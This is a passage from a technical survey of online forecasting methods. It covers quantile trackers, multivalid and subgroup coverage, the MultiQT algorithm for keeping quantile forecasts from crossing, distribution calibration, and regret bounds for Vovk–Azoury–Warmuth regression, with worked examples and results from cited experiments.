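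The kernel method's regret bound has a larger constant than gradient descent's. For admissions between 0 and 100, q = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, the kernel 1 + pp′ gives a regret bound of 6,000 against constant forecasts, neglecting ρ. Measuring forecasts from the middle of the range, with the kernel ¼ + (p − ½)(p′ − ½), reduces the bound to 3,000, compared with about 1,520 for gradient descent. However, a forecaster can add the subgroup tests to the kernel and get both low regret and correct coverage in every subgroup from the same forecasts. Each addition makes k_t larger, which loosens all the bounds a little.

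The method also takes more computation. With a general kernel, S_t has a term for every past round, so in round 10,000 the search needs about 450,000 kernel evaluations. This is still quick for daily or weekly forecasts. If the list of tests is finite, the forecaster can store the running totals instead, and the work per round hardly grows.

### How large a subgroup has to be

The bound limits how far the number of hits can be from its target, so the coverage error it allows depends on the subgroup's size. If 10,000 rounds are divided into 20 non-overlapping subgroups of 500, and the subgroups are the only tests, then each test has norm 1 and k_t is 1 in every round. Neglecting ρ, the number of hits in any subgroup is within √(q(1 − q) × 10,000) of its target. At q = 0.5 that is 50 hits in 500 rounds, or 10 percentage points of coverage. Running the algorithm separately for each subgroup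 replaces the 10,000 in the bound with 500.

| Level q | Coverage error allowed by the joint bound | Coverage error allowed with separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.9 | 6.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.95 | 4.4 points | 1.0 point |

The joint bound is much weaker because it limits only the sum of the squared totals, which can be at most 2,500 at q = 0.5. One subgroup could account for all of that and be off by 50 hits. If it were split equally among the 20 subgroups, each would be off by about 11 hits, or 2.2 points.

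With this kernel, the better bound also applies to the algorithm. Rounds from different subgroups have k = 0, so the algorithm never mixes them and is in effect 20 separate runs. If the kernel also includes a test that all the subgroups share, such as pp′, errors in one subgroup affect forecasts in another, and this argument no longer works.

The joint bound gives small subgroups little protection. At q = 0.9, it allows an error of 30 hits, so coverage in a subgroup of 50 rounds could be off by 60 percentage points.

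For subgroups that don't overlap, the simplest choice is a separate quantile tracker for each. With a step size of a tenth of the range, a tracker's coverage error after 500 rounds is at most 2.2 percentage points at every quantile level. This bound doesn't require randomness or any limit on ρ.

### When a joint method pays

Overlapping subgroups change the comparison. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each round, such as whether it is a weekend and whether schools are open. Each value of each feature defines a subgroup, which makes 20 subgroups. Every round belongs to ten of them, and each subgroup contains about 5,000 of the 10,000 rounds. The kernel also includes pp′, so k_t is at most 11, and at q = 0.9 the joint bound allows a coverage error of 2.0 points.

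To use separate runs, the forecaster would have to split the data into all 1,024 combinations of answers, with about ten rounds in each. Each run could be off by almost one hit. A subgroup contains 512 combinations, and if all their errors were in the same direction, its coverage would be off by 9.6 percentage points. Each run would also have hardly any data to learn a sensible forecast from.

Another good reason to use a joint method is that it can handle continuous features without cutting them into bands. With the occupancy kernel, one run covers tents of every width centred anywhere in the range. But the guarantee needs a lot of data. If occupancy is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tent that reaches 10 points to either side has total weight 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. At q = 0.9, the bound on its weighted coverage error is then 15.5 points, and it falls to 1.5 only after a million rounds.

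### Multivalid coverage

Gupta and colleagues had earlier defined a stricter standard, multivalid coverage. It requires correct coverage in every subgroup and also, within each subgroup, over the rounds with roughly the same forecast. When the only subgroup contains every round, it reduces to correct coverage at each forecast value, which is closely tied to swap regret.

They control the errors with a different sum. In place of squared totals, they add up

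exp(ηV) + exp(−ηV)

over every pairing of a subgroup with a small band of forecasts. The largest total dominates this sum, so the method concentrates on the worst error. Measured as a share of all T rounds, the error is of order √(log G/T) for G subgroups.

The logarithm helps when each round belongs to very many subgroups. Suppose there are 10,000 subgroups, each containing half of 10,000 rounds, so that k_t is about 5,000. At q = 0.9, the kernel bound then allows a coverage error of 42 percentage points, while the bound from exponentials, with ten forecast bands, is about 7 points before constants. With 20 subgroups, the bound from exponentials has no such advantage. The exponential method also needs a finite list of subgroups, or at least a limit on how many can contain the same round, whereas a kernel can cover infinitely many tests.

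The original algorithm for prediction intervals was impractical because the forecaster had to solve a very large optimisation problem in every round. An interval has two ends, so the forecaster could not simply search for a change of sign. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by forecasting a single number, such as the half-width of a range around another model's forecast.

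The MVP algorithm works much like the later algorithm by Dwork and colleagues. It divides the range into m bands. For each subgroup and band, it keeps a running total that adds 1 − q for a hit and subtracts q for a miss. In each round, it calculates a score for every band from the totals of the subgroups that the round belongs to, giving large errors exponentially more weight. If every score is positive, it forecasts the bottom of the range, and if every score is negative, it forecasts the top. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring bands whose scores have opposite signs and chooses at random between two points close to their shared boundary. The work per round depends on the numbers of bands and subgroups but not on t.

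Bastani and colleagues prove that the coverage error in a subgroup and band with n rounds shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, which is close to the best possible rate because chance alone causes errors of that size. But the constant grows roughly with the square root of the number of subgroup-band pairs. With 20 subgroups, ten bands and 500 rounds in a pair, the bound is far above 100 percentage points and therefore useless. They suspect that the large constant comes from their proof rather than from the algorithm. A simpler version of the algorithm has a much smaller constant but an error bound of order √T/n, where T is the total number of rounds. The two versions performed about equally well in their tests.

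On 20 years of stock returns, MVP and adaptive conformal inference had similar overall coverage, with adaptive conformal inference slightly closer to the target. Noise was then added that differed between 20 overlapping subgroups of days: every day, every second day, and so on up to every twentieth day. MVP still had correct coverage in every subgroup, but adaptive conformal inference did not.

In a harsher test, the data arrived in order of the size of the model's errors, from smallest to largest. Adaptive conformal inference, which guarantees only overall coverage, kept that coverage by predicting the whole range on most days, much like Perdomo and Recht's uninformative forecaster. MVP's forecasts followed the rising errors and remained informative, so the stricter standard made a practical difference in this test.

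### Gradient descent for subgroups

Ramalingam and colleagues study a simpler method, which extends the quantile tracker to overlapping subgroups. Each subgroup has a weight that starts at zero, and the forecast is the sum of the weights of the subgroups containing the round. Each of those weights rises by ηq after a miss and falls by η(1 − q) after a hit.

Adding up the updates shows that a subgroup's weight is always −η times its total of g. After N rounds in the subgroup, therefore,

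coverage error in the subgroup = |weight| / (ηN).

Coverage is correct in every subgroup if the weights grow more slowly than the subgroups do.

Gradient descent uses the same information as defensive forecasting. If the subgroups are the only tests and S_t's extra part is left out, S_t is the sum of the totals for today's subgroups. The defensive algorithm then uses only the sign of S_t and forecasts one end of the range. Gradient descent's forecast, −ηS_t, is proportional to S_t, so it can be sensible without any tests that involve the forecast.

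To limit the weights, suppose that outcomes lie between 0 and 1. A miss means that the forecast was below 1, and a hit means that it was at least 0. If each round belongs to at most m subgroups, the sum of the squared weights can therefore rise by at most η²m·max(q, 1 − q)² + 2ηq per round. Each weight is at most the square root of this sum, which gives

coverage error in the subgroup ≤ √(T(m·max(q, 1 − q)² + 2q/η)) / N.

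For η = 1 and q = 0.9, the gradient descent bound in the example with ten yes-or-no features is 6.3 points. Defensive forecasting guarantees 2.0 points but, unlike gradient descent, requires random forecasts and a limit on ρ.

The true error may be much smaller. Ramalingam and colleagues conjecture that, when every round is either fully in or fully out of each subgroup, the weights grow much more slowly than √T, or perhaps stay within a limit that depends only on the number of subgroups. The coverage error would then shrink roughly as 1/N. They could not prove this in general, but it is true for subgroups that don't overlap, where the method is just a set of separate trackers. It is false if rounds can belong partly to a subgroup, since the weight does grow like √T on a sequence of partial memberships that they constructed.

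Their experiments compared the method with MVP on three data sets, with q = 0.9 and η = 1:

| Data | Rounds | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of AMD shares, 2000–2020 | 5,283 | 20, by multiples of the day number |
| Noise from aircraft wing sections, with an artificial shift | 1,503 measurements, part of them for training | 6, by multiples of the round number |
| Incomes from the US census, California followed by Pennsylvania | 52,794 | 12, by race and sex, plus everyone |

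Gradient descent reached the target coverage much faster than MVP in all three, and MVP did not fully converge in some of the smaller subgroups. The weights stayed below a small constant throughout, as conjectured.

These results are less decisive than they look. MVP is also designed to keep coverage correct at each forecast value, and gradient descent is not. The comparison measured only coverage, and a step of η = 1 is very large when outcomes lie between 0 and 1. After a miss on a day that belongs to six subgroups, the forecast for another such day rises by 5.4 times the whole range of outcomes. It then takes many hits to bring the forecast back down to an informative level.

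Ramalingam and colleagues acknowledge that constant steps give the method no useful regret guarantee. Steps of about 1/√T, or 0.01 for 10,000 rounds, would restore the guarantee, but they raise the bound on the coverage error from 6.3 to 27 points in the example with ten features. A forecaster using this method should therefore compare several step sizes on pinball loss and on coverage in each subgroup.

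## How can many quantile levels be forecast together without crossing?

Two quantile forecasts cross when the higher level has the lower forecast. Suppose a hospital's median forecast is 100 admissions and its 0.6-quantile forecast is 90. Together they imply a 60% chance of at most 90 admissions but only a 50% chance of at most 100, which is impossible. A manager who used the 0.6-quantile forecast to be safer than the median would prepare fewer beds.

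Order also matters for prediction intervals. If the 0.1-quantile forecast never exceeds the 0.9-quantile forecast, every outcome at or below the first is also at or below the second. Subtracting the first forecast's coverage from the second's then gives the share of outcomes between them, which is 80% if both coverages are correct. If the forecasts cross, this subtraction can give the wrong share, and a 50% interval can extend beyond the 90% interval.

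Separate quantile trackers cross easily. When an outcome lands between the forecasts for levels 0.5 and 0.55, the lower forecast rises by 0.5η and the upper one falls by 0.45η, so they cross if the gap between them was smaller than 0.95η. When Ding and colleagues ran a separate tracker for each of the 23 levels on weekly COVID-19 death forecasts from the US Forecast Hub, at least one pair of forecasts crossed in 87% of weeks on average.

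Quantile forecasts can cross even when the data are not erratic. In *The Benefit of Being Bayesian in Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Lu and Yang (2024) drew independent outcomes from a single uniform distribution and saw crossings both with gradient descent and with separate copies of the MVP algorithm.

### Why ordering the forecasts afterwards fails

The obvious way to prevent crossing is to run a separate tracker for each quantile level and put the forecasts in order just before publishing them. One can either sort the forecasts or use projection, which replaces them with the closest ordered list in squared distance. For two crossed forecasts, projection replaces both with their average.

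Neither repair can raise the total pinball loss. The loss at level q equals q(y − p) + max(p − y, 0), and the formula for the second term is the same at every level. Swapping the hospital's forecasts of 100 and 90 therefore lowers the total by 0.1 × 10 = 1, whatever the outcome.

Coverage is the problem, because each tracker corrects the hits and misses of a forecast that nobody saw. Ding and colleagues prove this with a cycle of eight rounds, shown here with η = 4:

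| Round | Tracker for 0.5 | Tracker for 0.75 | Outcome | Levels with a hit | Levels with a hit after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | none | none |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 12.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 | 5 | both | both |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 5 | both | both |
| 6 | 8 | 13 | 5 | both | both |
| 7 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

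After round 8 both trackers are back at 10, and the adversary can repeat the cycle forever. The trackers' coverage matches their target levels exactly, with four hits in eight rounds at level 0.5 and six at level 0.75. Sorting swaps the two forecasts in round 3, so the published forecasts have three hits at level 0.5 and seven at level 0.75, or coverage of 37.5% and 87.5%. Projection publishes 13 at both levels in round 3, and both forecasts miss, so the median's coverage is again 37.5%.

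### The multi-level quantile tracker

The multi-level quantile tracker (MultiQT) of Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani avoids this by learning from the forecasts it publishes. It starts from the quantiles of any existing forecaster, provided they are in order, and keeps a hidden correction for each level. A forecaster who has only a point forecast can use it at every level, and one who has nothing can start from zero. Each round has three steps:

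1. Add the hidden correction at each level to the base forecast.
2. Publish the nearest ordered list.
3. When the outcome arrives, raise the hidden correction at level q by ηq if the published forecast missed, and lower it by η(1 − q) if the published forecast hit.

The projection in step 2 takes time proportional to the number of levels. The algorithm averages neighbouring values that are out of order and keeps merging groups until the whole list is ordered.

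In an example with levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, η = 4 and base forecasts of zero, the hidden values are (10, 9, 14). The first two are out of order, so MultiQT publishes (9.5, 9.5, 14). The outcome is 9.7. This is above both forecasts of 9.5, so the first hidden value rises by 1 to 11 and the second by 2 to 11. It is below the forecast of 14, so the third falls by 1 to 13. The new hidden values, (11, 11, 13), are in order.

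Two similar methods would have stored different values after the same round:

| Method | Update starts from | Hits and misses of | New stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trackers, ordered afterwards | hidden values | hidden values | (7, 11, 13) |
| Projected gradient descent | published forecasts | published forecasts | (10.5, 11.5, 13) |
| MultiQT | hidden values | published forecasts | (11, 11, 13) |

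The separate tracker at level 0.25 lowers its value to 7 because its own forecast of 10 was a hit, although the published forecast was a miss. Projected gradient descent uses the correct hits and misses but keeps no record that the first two values had crossed.

### Why this update works

MultiQT updates its hidden values using only the hits and misses of the published forecasts. As with a single tracker, the coverage error at each level therefore equals the distance between the first and last hidden values, divided by ηT. This error tends to zero if the hidden values grow more slowly than T.

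This argument fails for projected gradient descent because the projection also changes the stored values. Suppose the levels are 0.2 and 0.3, η = 10, and both forecasts are 50. An outcome of 60 moves them to 52 and 53. An outcome of 52.5 then moves them to 54 and 46, and the projection returns both to 50. If the adversary repeats these two rounds, coverage is 0% and 50% instead of 20% and 30%. Ding and colleagues use this construction in their proof, but they give the coverages as 50% and 100%, which doesn't match their steps.

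MultiQT would also publish 50 for both levels, but keep 54 for level 0.2 and 46 for level 0.3 as hidden values. While the published forecasts are equal, the adversary cannot place an outcome between them, so they hit or miss together. After a miss, the hidden value for 0.3 rises by 3 and the one for 0.2 by only 2. After a hit, they fall by 7 and 8. The crossing therefore shrinks by 1 each round and is gone after eight rounds.

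The general condition behind this is inward flow, which means that a small gradient step from the edge of the allowed region never leads out of it. For ordered lists, the edge is where two neighbouring forecasts are equal, and a step from there always moves the higher level's forecast up relative to the lower one's.

Inward flow keeps the hidden values under control. Let h_t be the list of hidden corrections, c_t the list of published ones (published forecast minus base forecast), and g_t the list of subgradients, 1{y_t ≤ p_t} − q at each level. The update gives

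‖h_{t+1}‖² = ‖h_t‖² − 2η g_t·h_t + η²‖g_t‖².

Because of inward flow, g_t·h_t is at least g_t·c_t. Suppose that the outcome is never more than R away from any base forecast. After a hit the published correction must be at least −R, and after a miss it must be below R, so each level adds at least −R to g_t·c_t. With m levels, the squared length of h_t therefore grows by at most m(η² + 2ηR) per round. If the corrections start at zero, dividing by ηT gives

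root-mean-square coverage error across levels ≤ √((1 + 2R/η)/T).

This proof simplifies the one by Ding and colleagues. Their theorem has the same 1/√T rate but a much larger constant, because it divides by the distance from the most extreme level to 0 or 1. With R = 10η and 10,000 rounds, the simplified bound is 4.6 percentage points, while their bound is over 200 points for the Forecast Hub's 23 levels, which is too large to be informative. Over 152 weeks, even the simplified bound is 37 points.

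If the base forecast is the same number at every level, neighbouring hidden values cross by at most η. Ding and colleagues use this to prove that the coverage error shrinks as 1/T, as it does for a single tracker. They leave open whether this faster rate holds for other base forecasts.

### Constraints that break the guarantee

Requiring neighbouring quantile forecasts to be at least some distance ε apart can ruin coverage. When two forecasts are exactly ε apart, an outcome between them moves them closer than ε, and the projection separates them again. The adversary can therefore put every outcome in the gap, above the lower forecast and below the upper one, so that their coverage is 0% and 100%. Replacing the projection in MultiQT with sorting fails in the same way, because sorting two crossed forecasts leaves a gap between them.

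*Constrained Gradient Equilibrium* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that inward flow is sufficient but not necessary, and that under some constraints no algorithm can succeed. Suppose a forecaster must give the probability of a yes-or-no event, may never go above 0.5, and wants the average forecast to match the event's frequency. The adversary tosses a coin to choose between a sequence in which the event never happens and one in which it happens in every round of the second half but never in the first. The forecaster can't tell the two sequences apart during the first half, so the forecasts must stay near zero in case the event never happens. If the event then happens throughout the second half, the forecaster can raise the overall average to at most about 0.25, although a constant forecast of 0.5 would have matched the event's frequency exactly.

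*Constrained Gradient Equilibrium* also tests methods on the volatility of Fannie Mae's shares. The task was to produce a 70% range inside a 90% range, with a soft limit on their width. Lazy gradient descent, the general method of which MultiQT is a special case, had much larger coverage errors than the paper's new algorithm and exceeded the width limit by more. Plain gradient descent remained competitive. These results aren't evidence against MultiQT when the only constraint is that the quantiles stay in order, but a forecaster who also limits the width of the ranges can't rely on MultiQT's guarantee.

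### Loss, step size and late outcomes

Ding and colleagues also bound the regret against the best constant corrections chosen in hindsight. Starting from zero, the average regret per level is at most

R²/(ηT) + η/2.

When the comparison is with making no correction, the proof shows that MultiQT's average pinball loss can exceed the base forecaster's by at most η/2 per level, where η is the step size.

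Larger steps improve the coverage bound but worsen the regret bound. For R = 100 and 10,000 rounds, a step of 1.4 gives the lowest regret bound, 1.4 per round, but allows a coverage error of 12 points. A step of 10 reduces the allowed coverage error to 4.6 points but raises the regret bound to 5.1. If steps are proportional to T^{−1/3}, both bounds shrink at that rate. Ding and colleagues don't know whether every algorithm faces such a trade-off.

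Outcomes often arrive late. A team that forecasts four weeks ahead issues three more forecasts before it can check the first. MultiQT then updates with the newest outcome available, but the hidden corrections have moved since the forecast that this outcome scores. If D further forecasts go out in the meantime, the bound on the extra loss relative to the base forecaster rises from η/2 to (2D + 1)η/2, and the coverage bound becomes

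√((2D + 1 + 2R/η)/T).

For D = 3, the loss bound is seven times as large. The coverage bound grows by only 13% if R = 10η, because the term 2R/η doesn't depend on the delay.

### Tests on deaths, wind and solar power

Ding and colleagues tested MultiQT on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states. They kept 15 teams that had no missing forecasts and at least 50 weeks of data for every state, which gave 750 series at each horizon from one to four weeks. The series ran for 68 to 152 weeks. MultiQT corrected each team's forecasts for each state separately, with a delay of up to three rounds at the longer horizons.

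The step was a tenth of the 90th percentile of the absolute errors over the previous 50 weeks, with a minimum of 0.1. The theorems assume a fixed step, so they don't cover this version.

Some teams' raw forecasts were already well calibrated, while others were consistently too high or too low, or had ranges that were too narrow or too wide. In California, for example, one team's forecasts were too narrow and usually too low. Calibration error here is the distance between coverage and q, averaged over the 23 levels. Averaged over states, MultiQT reduced this error for every team at every horizon, to nearly zero for most teams. Pinball loss barely changed and often fell slightly. The paper shows these changes in graphs but doesn't tabulate the numbers.

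MultiQT compensates for chance deviations in coverage as well as real bias, so its low calibration error overstates how much it has learned about the true quantiles. The pinball losses are better evidence that the corrections did not make the forecasts worse.

The energy data came from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which had forecast output at 264 wind sites and 226 proposed solar sites in Texas for every day of 2018. Each noon, it issued forecasts at 99 quantile levels for every hour of the next day. The researchers ran MultiQT separately for 2, 6 and 10 a.m. and 2, 6 and 10 p.m. For the three p.m. hours, the previous day's outcome wasn't available by noon, so the delay was one round.

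The raw wind forecasts were generally too high, and the raw solar forecasts were much too narrow. MultiQT brought coverage close to the target at every level. Pinball loss never rose much, and it fell considerably at many solar sites because the raw forecasts were so poor.

At 2 a.m. and 10 p.m., solar output was always zero, and so were the raw forecasts at every level. MultiQT was nearly perfectly calibrated even at these hours. This is possible only if its 0.9-quantile forecast was negative about one time in ten, as a single tracker's would be on constant zeros.

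Ding and colleagues tested MultiQT only against the raw forecasts, so it isn't clear how it compares with other methods that keep levels in order. *Online Conformal Prediction* (2026), for instance, proposes two methods that give nested ranges and preserve long-run coverage. MultiQT also guarantees coverage only overall, not within subgroups. The multivalid methods for subgroups could in principle handle many levels without crossings, but Ding and colleagues note that they would require solving a difficult optimisation problem in every round.

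### Forecasting the whole distribution

MultiQT needs a fixed list of levels. Other methods forecast a whole distribution, from which a user could read off any quantile. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2025) corrects the distribution function F_t of an existing forecaster. The method divides the probabilities from 0 to 1 into bands and runs a separate calibration algorithm for yes-or-no events in each band. If the base forecaster gives a 90% chance of at most 100 admissions, but events it assigned a 90% chance have been happening 80% of the time, the algorithm for that band learns to output a probability near 80%.

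This gives two guarantees against an adversary, both up to a tolerance ε that the forecaster chooses. First, for any threshold z, among the rounds in which the published probability of an outcome at or below z was p, the share with such an outcome is close to p. Second, the average CRPS is eventually at most ε worse than the base forecaster's. A smaller ε takes longer to reach, because the part of the calibration error that shrinks with time is of order 1/(ε√T).

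The adjusted probabilities are not guaranteed to stay in order, because the algorithms in different bands run independently. Suppose the base forecast gives a 50% probability of at most 100 admissions and a 60% probability of at most 110. The algorithms could change these to 60% and 55%. No distribution has such probabilities, and quantiles read from them are ambiguous. Rearranging the probabilities afterwards could spoil their calibration, much as sorting quantile forecasts spoils their coverage.

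Deshpande and colleagues tested the method on four public data sets, with Bayesian ridge regression as the base forecaster. Their calibration score adds up the squared differences between the expected and actual shares of outcomes in each band of probability, so lower is better:

| Data | Base forecaster | Correction designed for random data | New method without random draws | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
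| Toxicity to water fleas | 0.0081 | 0.0055 | 0.0058 | 0.0027 |
| Toxicity to minnows | 0.0111 | 0.0097 | 0.0084 | 0.0031 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.332 | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.116 |
| Comments on Facebook posts | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.052 |

The full method draws its published probabilities at random, which improved the score on all four data sets, but the error on the building data remained large.

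They also used the corrected forecasts in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the lowest point of an unknown function, using a model's uncertainty to decide where to look next. The search found lower average values on all four functions in their table. But each average covers only five runs, and only one difference is clearly larger than the statistical noise.

The Bayesian method of Zhang, Lu and Yang keeps the quantiles from crossing by taking them all from one distribution in each round. For outcomes between 0 and R, the distribution in round t gives weight 1/√t to a uniform distribution over that range and the rest to the t − 1 past outcomes. This is equivalent to adding √t + 1 imaginary outcomes, spread evenly over the range, to the real ones. In round 100, there are 99 real outcomes and 11 imaginary ones.

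The imaginary outcomes keep the forecast from jumping. Suppose outcomes alternate between 100 and 0, starting with 100. The plain median of past outcomes, with ties going to the smaller value, is 100 before every 0 and 0 before every 100, so it loses 50 per round, twice the average loss of any constant forecast between 0 and 100. The Bayesian median is 54.5 in round 100 and 50 in round 101, and its loss stays close to 25 per round.

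Zhang, Lu and Yang prove that regret is of order R√T at every level at once, even if users choose their levels as they go along. However, they guarantee coverage only when outcomes are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. In that case, with 95% probability, the chance that the outcome in round 1,000 falls at or below the forecast is within 7.7 percentage points of q for every level q.

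Without that assumption, coverage can fall far below its target. Suppose outcomes rise steadily from 0 to 100 over 10,000 rounds. From about round 100, the Bayesian 0.9-quantile is always below the next outcome, because the predictive distribution puts nearly all its weight on smaller past values. Coverage is then about 1% instead of 90%. But the forecaster's average loss is about 4.3 per round, slightly less than the best constant's 4.5, so the failure does not show up in the regret bound.

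A version that gives more weight to recent outcomes achieved 89.9% coverage on the volatility of AMD's shares, against a target of 90%. Adaptive conformal inference achieved 90.1%, with almost the same pinball loss, and MVP achieved 89.3%.

Low regret would be of little use to a hospital whose 0.9-quantile forecast is too low 99% of the time, although Zhang, Lu and Yang argue that coverage is a poor standard for adversarial data. The hospital could use the Bayesian quantiles as MultiQT's base forecasts, because they are always in order. With outcomes between 0 and 100, a step size of 1 and 10,000 rounds, the root-mean-square coverage error across levels would be at most 14 percentage points, and the average pinball loss would rise by at most 0.5 per level.

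## How small can squared-error regret be when the outcome is a vector?

Under squared error, a forecaster can keep regret against the best linear rule to order log T, even on adversarial data, whereas pinball regret can grow as √T. If the outcome vector's Euclidean norm has a fixed limit, the main term of the squared-error bound does not depend on the number of outcomes.

### Why curvature helps

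Suppose a fair coin decides whether each outcome is −1 or 1. A forecast p then has an expected squared error of 1 + p², so every forecaster loses at least 1 per round on average. The best constant in hindsight is the average outcome m, which has a total loss of T − Tm² over T rounds. Its advantage over always forecasting 0 is Tm², which averages exactly 1 for any T because m² averages 1/T. Under the pinball loss at q = 0.5, the same advantage averages about 0.4√T, or 40 after 10,000 rounds.

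The total squared error is curved, so when slightly more outcomes fall on one side, its minimum stays near 0, and moving the prediction from 0 to that minimum gains little. The total pinball loss is a straight line between −1 and 1, so even a small imbalance tilts it and moves the best constant all the way to one end.

A cleverer adversary biases each toss towards the side that is ahead, which makes the final average larger. This raises the regret to order log T, but no higher.

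### Ridge regression and the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster

For a single outcome, online ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

λ‖w‖² + Σ_{s<t} (w·x_s − y_s)²

and forecasts r_t = w·x_t. The penalty λ keeps the weights small while data are scarce. Let A_t be λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of x_s x_sᵀ up to round t, and let v_t be the sum of y_s x_s. The ridge forecast is then r_t = x_tᵀA_{t−1}⁻¹v_{t−1}.

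The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth (VAW) forecaster adds (w·x_t)² to the sum before minimising, as if today's outcome were going to be 0. This shrinks the ridge forecast to

p_t = r_t/(1 + a_t), where a_t = x_tᵀA_{t−1}⁻¹x_t.

The number a_t measures how unusual today's features are. Suppose there is one feature, λ = 1, and in each of the first 100 rounds the feature was 0.1 and the outcome was 1. If the feature is 10 in round 101, ridge regression forecasts 50, although every earlier outcome was 1. Here a_t is also 50, so the VAW forecast is 50/(1 + 50), or about 0.98.

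*Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) includes a full proof of the VAW regret bound. Let M_t be the smallest value of the ridge objective after t rounds. A new outcome raises it by (y_t − r_t)²/(1 + a_t), and expanding the squares gives

(p_t − y_t)² = M_t − M_{t−1} + y_t² a_t/(1 + a_t) − r_t² a_t/(1 + a_t)².

The last term only helps, so the proof can drop it. Adding up the rounds leaves M_T, which for any weights w is at most λ‖w‖² plus the total loss of w. Hence

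Regret against w ≤ λ‖w‖² + Σ y_t² a_t/(1 + a_t).

Each a_t/(1 + a_t) is at most ln(1 + a_t), and 1 + a_t equals det A_t/det A_{t−1}. The logarithms therefore add up to ln(det A_T/λⁿ), the logarithm of a product of n eigenvalues. If no feature vector is longer than X, these eigenvalues add up to at most n + TX²/λ, and their product is largest when they are all equal. With outcomes of size at most Y,

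Regret ≤ λ‖w‖² + Y² · n · ln(1 + TX²/(λn)).

The logarithm comes from the curvature of the squared loss. Along any direction that keeps recurring in the features, A_t grows in proportion to t, so a_t shrinks as 1/t and its sum over T rounds grows as log T.

Ridge regression has a similar guarantee if the forecaster clips its forecasts to [−Y, Y], but the logarithmic term is four times as large. The VAW forecaster doesn't need to know Y because it doesn't clip.

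*Optimal Online Generalized Linear Regression with Stochastic Noise* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports that no method can improve on the order nY² log T for adversarial outcomes. If the outcomes follow one fixed linear rule plus random noise, the noise variance replaces Y² in the main term. For outcomes between −5 and 5 and noise of variance 1, this lowers that factor from 25 to 1. In the paper's simulations, ridge-type forecasts had much lower regret on random outcomes than on adversarial ones with the same limits.

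Low regret doesn't help much when the best rule changes, as with quantiles that drift. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) gives the example of outcomes that are −1 in the first half and 1 in the second. Over 1,000 rounds, a VAW forecaster with a constant feature and λ = 1 loses about 1,002, nearly all of it after the change. Its regret is only 2, because the best constant, 0, loses 1,000. A forecaster that repeated the last outcome would lose about 5. The usual remedy is to give old rounds less weight, and *A hierarchical Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster with discounting for online regression in RKHS* (2025) combines several forecasters with different discount rates.

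### From one outcome to many

For d outcomes that share n features, a linear rule is a matrix W with one row of weights per outcome. The VAW forecasts for all d outcomes use the same matrix A_t, which depends only on the features, so the forecaster has to update it only once per round.

The regret bounds for the separate outcomes also add up neatly. The squared weights sum to ‖W‖², the squared Frobenius norm of W, and the squared outcomes sum to ‖y_t‖². If Y now limits the length of the whole outcome vector,

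Regret ≤ λ‖W‖² + Y² · n · ln(1 + TX²/(λn)).

With n = 20, T = 1,000 and X = Y = λ = 1, the second term is 20 × ln 51, or about 79. That is about 0.08 per round, while always forecasting zero incurs a loss of up to 1 per round.

The number of outcomes, d, doesn't appear in the second term. For example, if each entry of the vector is one state's share of national admissions, the shares add up to 1, so the vector's length is at most 1 however many states there are.

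The bound again includes a factor of d if each outcome is limited separately, as in *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* and *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026). A vector of twenty outcomes, each between −1 and 1, can have length √20, so Y² is 20 and the second term rises to 1,573, which is still only 0.08 per outcome per round. Adding outcomes also adds rows to W, which can increase ‖W‖².

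### The best possible strategy without features

If there are no features and the comparison is with the best constant vector, the exact worst-case regret is known. Koolen, Malek and Bartlett, in *Efficient Minimax Strategies for Square Loss Games*, derive minimax strategies, which have the lowest possible worst-case regret. For outcomes of length at most 1, the forecast in round t is c_t times the sum of all earlier outcomes, where

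c_T = 1/T and c_{t−1} = c_t + c_t².

The worst-case regret is the sum of all the c_t, which is at most 1 + ln T in any number of dimensions. For T = 1,000, this bound is 7.9 and the exact sum is about 5.4. The VAW forecaster with a constant feature and λ = 1 guarantees regret of at most 7.9, so its worst-case regret is at most 50% above the minimum.

The minimax strategy's early forecasts are closer to zero than the VAW forecaster's. In round 2 of 1,000, it forecasts 0.14 times the first outcome, compared with a third for VAW. However, the minimax strategy requires the number of rounds, T, to be known in advance.

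Koolen and colleagues also solve the case in which each outcome is one of K categories and the forecast is a list of K probabilities. The regret is at most (1 − 1/K)(1 + ln T), so going from two categories to a million only about doubles the bound. Their strategies also work when some errors count more than others. For outcomes in the ball, this weighting multiplies the regret bound by the largest weight.

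### Bounds for every rule and every scale

The VAW bound depends on the units of the features. If a forecaster records a feature in thousands instead of units, that feature's weight becomes 1,000 times as large and its penalty a million times as large. A better guarantee would hold for rules with weights of any size and features on any scale.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* that this is possible with one feature, where their algorithm has regret of order log T. It is impossible with two or more features, because even when every outcome is −1 or 1, an adversary can force regret arbitrarily close to T, the total loss from always forecasting 0.

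In each round, the adversary tosses a fair coin to set the outcome and picks features for which the best rule so far would forecast 0. These features are also far larger than earlier ones in the same direction, so a small change to the weights can fit the new outcome while barely affecting the fit to the old ones. The best rule in hindsight therefore fits almost every coin toss.

This attack needs extreme data. To force regret of 0.99 per round for 1,000 rounds, the adversary must make the longest feature vector more than 10⁴⁹⁰ times as long as the first. Ordinary computer arithmetic can only represent numbers up to about 10³⁰⁸. The adversary could shrink all the features to length at most 1, but the best rule would then need enormous weights.

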